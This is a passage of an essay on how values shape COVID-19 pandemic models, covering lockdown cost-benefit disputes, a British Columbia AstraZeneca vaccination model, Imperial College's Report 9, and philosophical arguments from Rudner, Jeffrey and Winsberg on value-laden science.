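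The experts Alexander consulted also objected repeatedly that he had compared the wrong options. They wanted to discuss early testing and contact tracing, faster vaccine production and better-timed restrictions, while he kept asking whether strict or loose states had done better. An online game based on one of the first-wave models illustrates their point. Players choose Czech restrictions month by month, and the designers plot each result by deaths and economic damage. The real Czech response did worse than the best strategies, so in the game's model the country could have had fewer deaths without more economic damage. When Alexander applied the same restrictions at different times, the results were disastrous. If better options were available, strict rules could have done better than loose ones without being a good choice.

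### Which inputs evidence could settle

Several of these disputes are factual. Better data could show whether closures or masks reduced deaths in the stricter states, how much long COVID adds to the toll, and how much a stricter month lowers well-being. Whether an early lockdown replaces a later one is also a factual question, although nobody can observe the answer. Philippe Lemoine's position depends partly on such facts. In an exchange posted in *Struggling to estimate the effects of policies on coronavirus outcomes*, he says he supported the first lockdown but came to think that restrictions generally needed huge effects to pass a cost-benefit test. He is right if a stricter month loses 20% of its value, but not if it loses 1.6%.

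Other inputs depend on what people value, and more data cannot settle them. One is whether a death at 80 should count as much as a death at 40. Another is how to weigh a loss of $64 billion, which Alexander pointed out could mean half of Jeff Bezos's fortune or a year without pay for a million middle-class workers. He thought that properly accounting for who bears the loss might change the cost tenfold.

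Liberty raises a similar difficulty, because a person may object to an order that hardly affects their mood. Ruhm calls the "loss of liberty" a normative matter that is difficult to price, and instead offers as a benchmark the value of the lives saved by strong rather than weak restrictions, $1.3 trillion to $5.2 trillion. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, an opponent of lockdowns, argues in *Covid Heterodoxy* (2021) that some activities make life worth living and can outweigh a reduction in risk.

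Clark and Lepinteur's data can support opposite verdicts on lockdowns, depending on how deaths are valued. They also calculated how many deaths a month of stricter rules would have to prevent to be worth it, counting deaths only through their effect on the life satisfaction of the people surveyed. That effect was small and statistically uncertain. For a country of Sweden's size, three months of stricter rules would have to prevent about 10,800 deaths, far more than Alexander's upper limit of 6,000, so by this measure the lockdown was not worth it. The Danish lockdown was worth it when the same drop in satisfaction from stricter rules is weighed against the years of life saved.

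## Whether the modelling choices can be made neutrally

Alexander had to decide openly how much a year of life is worth. A model that only estimates deaths leaves such judgments to its readers, but its makers still have to decide which outcomes to count, which policies to compare and which assumptions to vary. Several philosophers of science argue that these decisions also depend on values.

### The choices in one vaccine model

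British Columbia had planned to give its AstraZeneca vaccine to about 300,000 essential workers in the spring of 2021, but on 29 March it stopped offering the vaccine to people under 55 because of rare, sometimes fatal blood clots. Amin Adibi and two colleagues then modelled two options, vaccinating front-line workers with AstraZeneca immediately or making them wait. The model compared deaths from COVID-19 with deaths from clots across the province, as well as an individual's risk of dying under each option. *Vaccinate More Essential Workers to Save Lives, Study Finds* (Wyton, 2021) reports the researchers' estimate that vaccinating all essential workers over 30 could prevent more than 45,000 cases and 127 deaths that year.

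Adibi and three other researchers later examined the model for value judgments in *Value judgments in a COVID-19 vaccination model* (Harvard, Winsberg and colleagues, 2021). They use the term for choices that scientific criteria alone can't settle. The first was to build the model at all, since some people thought the evidence already showed that vaccination should continue, or that it should stop. Most of the others concern what went into the model.

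| Choice | In the model | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Infections, hospital admissions, deaths, long COVID, clots | Costs, non-fatal side effects of the vaccine |
| Traits of people | Age, sex, front-line work | Race, income, postal code, occupation, household size |
| R | 1.15, 1.35 and 1.5 | Anything below 1.15 |
| Risk of a clot | 1 in 153,000 (21% fatal) and 1 in 100,000 (40% fatal) | 1 in 50,000 |

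The choice of which options to compare also matters. Neither option gives front-line workers a Pfizer or Moderna vaccine straight away, even though the province had already redirected some of those doses to police, school staff and other groups.

The range of R values in the model is one such choice, and it affects what readers learn. In April 2021, R in the north of the province was between 0.93 and 1.02, below every value in the model. Suppose someone there who works from home has a 3 in 10,000 chance of catching the virus this week and, if infected, a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Suppose also that the weekly chance of infection changes by a factor of R each week, and that the AstraZeneca vaccine protects fully from the first day. The table compares the risk of waiting eight weeks for another vaccine with the risk of dying from a clot.

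| R | Deaths per million from waiting | If clots kill 1.4 per million (1 in 153,000) | If clots kill 4 per million (1 in 100,000) | If clots kill 8 per million (1 in 50,000, 40% fatal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.0 | Vaccinate now | Wait | Wait |
| 1.15 | 4.1 | Vaccinate now | Vaccinate now | Wait |
| 1.35 | 8.6 | Vaccinate now | Vaccinate now | Vaccinate now |
| 1.5 | 14.8 | Vaccinate now | Vaccinate now | Vaccinate now |

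Every combination within the modellers' ranges favours vaccinating now, and the three that favour waiting lie outside them. Adibi and colleagues concluded that the benefits "far outweigh the risk" for people over 40, but warned that risks vary widely within an age group. Their conclusion for the province as a whole is much better supported, because even at a clot risk of 1 in 50,000, vaccinating 300,000 workers would cause about six clots and two or three deaths, compared with 127 deaths prevented.

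It is less clear that the choice of R was a value judgment. The modellers may have set R above 1 simply because the province's epidemic was growing. In *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, Ward distinguishes choices that values motivate from choices that merely affect things people value. The example shows only that the choice of R affected things people value. Harvard and colleagues suspect that modellers who put the common good first will tend to leave out variables that might discourage vaccination. As evidence, they cite health economists who said they had left out age and sex to prevent discrimination. So values do sometimes motivate modelling choices, but this doesn't show that they motivated the choice of R.

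### How bad a mistake would be

Richard Rudner made the general argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more certainty that a drug contains no poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

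Decision theory makes this precise. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true, A the harm of accepting it if it is false, and B the harm of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting it does less expected harm when (1 − p) × A is smaller than p × B, which means:

p > A ÷ (A + B)

If selling a broken buckle is ten times as bad as throwing away a good one, the manufacturer needs to be about 91% sure that a buckle is good before selling it. If poisoning patients is a thousand times as bad as discarding a safe drug, the manufacturer needs to be about 99.9% sure that the drug is safe. Evidence about whether the product is sound can't determine how bad each error would be.

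Heather Douglas, the philosopher who wrote *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, extended the argument to choices made earlier in research, such as how to classify unclear evidence. These choices can also lead to errors in either direction, and they affect the data before anyone tests a hypothesis.

COVID-19 death counts, for example, depend on the rules for assigning a cause of death. *Non-epistemic factors in epidemiological models* (Amoretti and Lalumera, 2021) examines the World Health Organization's rules for death certificates. A doctor has to name one underlying cause, even when a patient had both COVID-19 and heart disease, and the rules favour the cause that public health measures could best have prevented. A death can count as COVID-19 without a positive test. Under stricter rules, the same epidemic would have fewer recorded deaths, and a model fitted to them would give a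 lower estimate of infections. The WHO's rules reflect a public health goal, but they may also be more accurate where tests are scarce.

In *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, Winsberg and Harvard (2024) apply the same reasoning to Imperial College London's Report 9, which projected 510,000 deaths in Great Britain. Its fatality rates came from the Chinese province of Hubei, where nobody knew how many people had caught the virus. The researchers estimated this from evacuation flights, on which six of 689 passengers tested positive. One more positive test would have lowered the fatality estimate by a seventh. They could instead have used data from the Diamond Princess cruise ship, where everyone had been tested but few people were middle-aged. The Hubei rates implied that 2.9% of those infected on the ship would die, but 1.4% did. Using the ship's data might have roughly halved the projected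 deaths.

Winsberg and Harvard argue that researchers who worry more about COVID-19 deaths than about the harms of restrictions will be more inclined to choose the Hubei data. That may be so, but the data also covered far more people of all ages, which was a good scientific reason to choose it. The choice turned out well, since the resulting 0.9% fatality rate for Britain was close to the 1% that Knock and colleagues later estimated for the start of England's first wave.

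### Leaving the decision to others

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he proposed that they assign probabilities and let other people decide what to do. One advantage is that people can use the same result for different purposes. A weak belt buckle is embarrassing in a classroom but could kill a mountaineer, so no single standard of proof suits both uses. If the buckle is given a 95% chance of being sound, each wearer can decide whether that is high enough.

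Rudner had anticipated this and argued that stating a probability means accepting that the probability is correct. Jeffrey answered that being 95% confident of something doesn't require accepting a further hypothesis about one's confidence. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, points out that Jeffrey still didn't think scientists were free of values. Jeffrey saw "great practical difficulties" in choosing a rule for turning evidence into probabilities without relying on values, since no such rule is objectively correct. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that people who advise governments can't avoid value judgments either, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results.

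Modellers can give an even simpler version of Jeffrey's reply by saying that they only work out what follows from stated assumptions. For example, supporters and opponents of lockdowns must both accept that about 4,700 people die in the imaginary city of a million if R stays at 3.

This defence works for a single result if the modellers state all their assumptions. The Imperial model had more than 900 inputs, so few readers could take in the full list of conditions behind one of its projections. One assumption was that people who keep their distance from others become 25% more likely to catch the virus at home. Winsberg and Harvard note that no data favoured 25% over 35%.

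They also contrast the Imperial scenarios with climate projections. Climate modellers usually start from a given path of greenhouse gas concentrations and leave open which policies would lead to it. The Imperial team started from policies such as closing schools, so they had to estimate how each would change people's contacts. Assuming that schools close requires a guess about where the children will go instead, which modellers could avoid by assuming that contacts fall by half without specifying a policy.

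Even if modellers state every assumption, they can run only some of the possible scenarios. The philosopher Gregor Betz, whose argument Ward discusses, suggested that a scientist could avoid using values by rolling a die when the evidence doesn't settle a choice. Critics such as P. D. Magnus answered that deciding to roll a die is itself a practical decision. The die could keep a modeller's values from determining which R numbers to run, but if it picked 1.15, 1.35 and 1.5, people in northern British Columbia would still lack the result they needed.

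Modellers also choose which results to put in the summary. Suppose one policy prevents 100 deaths among people with eight years left to live, and another prevents 30 deaths among people with 40 years left. The first saves more lives, but the second saves more years of life (1,200 rather than 800). A summary that gives only one of these results is accurate but favours one policy. Amoretti and Lalumera give school closures as a possible example, because closures may reduce deaths now but lead to more years of life being lost later if children who miss school die younger.

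A summary can also leave out conditions, as when the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's summary did not mention the earlier advice that the 23,000 figure assumed. Report 9 called suppression "the only viable strategy". Its projections covered infections, hospital care and deaths, but not schooling or incomes. The report acknowledged that the social and economic effects would be profound, so its conclusion required a judgment that they were worth accepting.

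### Facts that critics can correct and standards they cannot

The models can still be useful and more than a matter of opinion. Amoretti and Lalumera draw on the philosopher Helen Longino, for whom science is objective to the extent that people with different views can test and criticise its claims. Many of the pandemic models meet that standard fairly well, including the Imperial team's European model, whose critics could rerun its code.

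In 2020, the philosophers Eric Winsberg, Jason Brennan and Chris Surprenant argued that governments must meet a high standard of evidence before restricting basic liberties, and that the data and models behind the lockdowns were too poor to meet it. Van Basshuysen and White (2021), in *Were Lockdowns Justified?*, checked their factual claims and found several serious mistakes.

Winsberg and his co-authors cited a World Health Organization figure of 3.4% to show that early fatality estimates were too high, but the Imperial model used 0.9%. They also faulted the Imperial model for a prediction of deaths in Sweden that came from a different model. As evidence that Neil Ferguson habitually exaggerates, they wrote that his group had predicted about 136,000 deaths from mad cow disease, which was the top of a range that began at 63. They also attributed to him a bird flu forecast that a United Nations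 official had made. They suggested that deaths from layoffs might already be close to those from the virus. Their source was a LinkedIn article whose worst case put such deaths at 63% of projected COVID-19 deaths, which assumed far more unemployment than the United States ever had.

Van Basshuysen and White are less convincing on two other points. They call Report 9 "remarkably accurate" because intensive care demand peaked at 4,000 beds in one of its scenarios, and patients in England occupied about 3,900. They reasonably chose that scenario for its resemblance to what Britain did, but another with slightly lower transmission and earlier measures gives a peak of 1,600. They also list a dozen studies that found lockdowns effective. The list refutes the claim that there was no evidence, but it includes the European analysis by Flaxman and colleagues, whose model allowed only government measures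 to lower R. Most of the studies also appeared too late to inform the decisions of March 2020.

The mistakes about Sweden, Ferguson and layoffs all make lockdowns look less justified. Winsberg and his co-authors had argued that professional pressures lead epidemiologists to overestimate diseases, and a similar suspicion could apply to critics who value liberty highly. But a pattern of errors does not prove its cause in either case. Van Basshuysen and White point out, for example, that early fatality estimates tend to be too high because doctors find the most severe cases first.

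Correcting the facts does not settle whether the lockdowns were justified, and van Basshuysen and White don't claim that it does. They suggest that an emergency may call for a lower standard of evidence, since delay can also lead to deaths. In Rudner's terms, the two sides disagree about how bad each kind of mistake would be. If an unnecessary lockdown is nine times as bad as failing to impose a necessary one, a government should be 90% sure that a lockdown is necessary before acting. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it needs to be just over 50% sure. Better epidemiology could make the government more or less sure, but it would not change the threshold.

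### Stating the purpose and showing the alternatives

The easiest remedy is to state what a model is for. Winsberg and Harvard compare models to subway maps, which can distort distances because passengers only need to know where to change trains. They hold that modellers and the officials who use their work are morally responsible for matching a model to its purpose. The AstraZeneca model was adequate for planning a province's vaccinations but not for advising someone in the north who worked from home. Saying so prominently would have prevented much of the confusion, though stating a purpose would not have settled which fatality data the Imperial team should use.

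Another proposal is that scientists disclose the values behind their choices, so that readers can adjust for them. Amoretti and Lalumera want facts and values separated and discussed in public. Winsberg argues that nobody can do this in practice, because scientists often can't tell how much a choice reflects their reading of the evidence and how much it reflects their values. A general statement of values doesn't help much either. If an expert who has "erred on the side of caution" tells you it is safe to cross the road, you still don't know how cautious the expert was.

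The same difficulty affects proposals for passing values in the other direction, to scientists. Wendy Parker suggests that the people who will use a model give scientists a brief that includes which errors they most want to avoid. S. Andrew Schroeder suggests that scientists use values obtained from the public. Winsberg objects that no such brief could be detailed enough. In a South African model of minimum alcohol prices, researchers divided drinkers into fifths by wealth. Dividing them into tenths would have shown whether the policy took money from the very poorest, but it might also have distracted readers from the lives saved. Few people writing a brief would think to cover that choice.

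Winsberg is probably right that modellers can't write down all their values, but readers often don't need them if they can see the results under different choices. Harvard and colleagues suggest calculating how high the clot risk would have to be for a person to be better off waiting. In the example above with R at 1.15, that threshold is about one clot in 97,000 vaccinations, if 40% of clots are fatal. A reader can compare it with the latest estimate of the risk without knowing anything about the modellers.

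Modellers can't do this for 900 inputs, but they may not have to. Winsberg and Harvard report that when Edeling and colleagues studied the Imperial model, three inputs accounted for almost two-thirds of the variation in its results: how long infected people take to become infectious, how well distancing works, and how soon infected people isolate. But the study appeared in November 2020, long after the first lockdowns.

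Even then, readers disagreed about what the study meant. Winsberg and Harvard report that for most values of these inputs, suppression led to five or six times as many deaths as the Imperial team had projected. They conclude that the team could not have shown that suppression had much benefit. Van Basshuysen and White cite the same study as support for the team's main claims. Winsberg and Harvard's conclusion seems too strong. Report 9's highest death toll under suppression was 48,000, and six times that is 288,000, still little more than half of the 510,000 projected with no measures. Whether suppression would still have looked better than milder measures depends on how much the death tolls under those measures would also have risen.

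Someone still has to choose which alternatives to show, and Harvard and colleagues want members of the public to take part in that choice. They argue that scientists are no better equipped than anyone else to make ethical judgments, and admit that the AstraZeneca model had no formal public involvement. Winsberg also favours collaboration but doubts that it will be easy. Modellers would have to explain the choices to a panel without steering it, and someone would have to decide what happens when the modellers and the panel disagree. He concedes that these problems may be at least as bad as those of the other proposals.

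A panel would find it easier to choose outcomes and scenarios than technical inputs. It could ask for years of life lost as well as deaths, or for a scenario in which people become more cautious without a lockdown, and let the modellers estimate R. In an emergency there may be no time even for that. Report 9, for example, appeared only a week before Britain locked down. Counterfactuals about the past are less urgent. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its estimate more than five years after the lockdown, long enough to have asked the public which alternatives it wanted to see.
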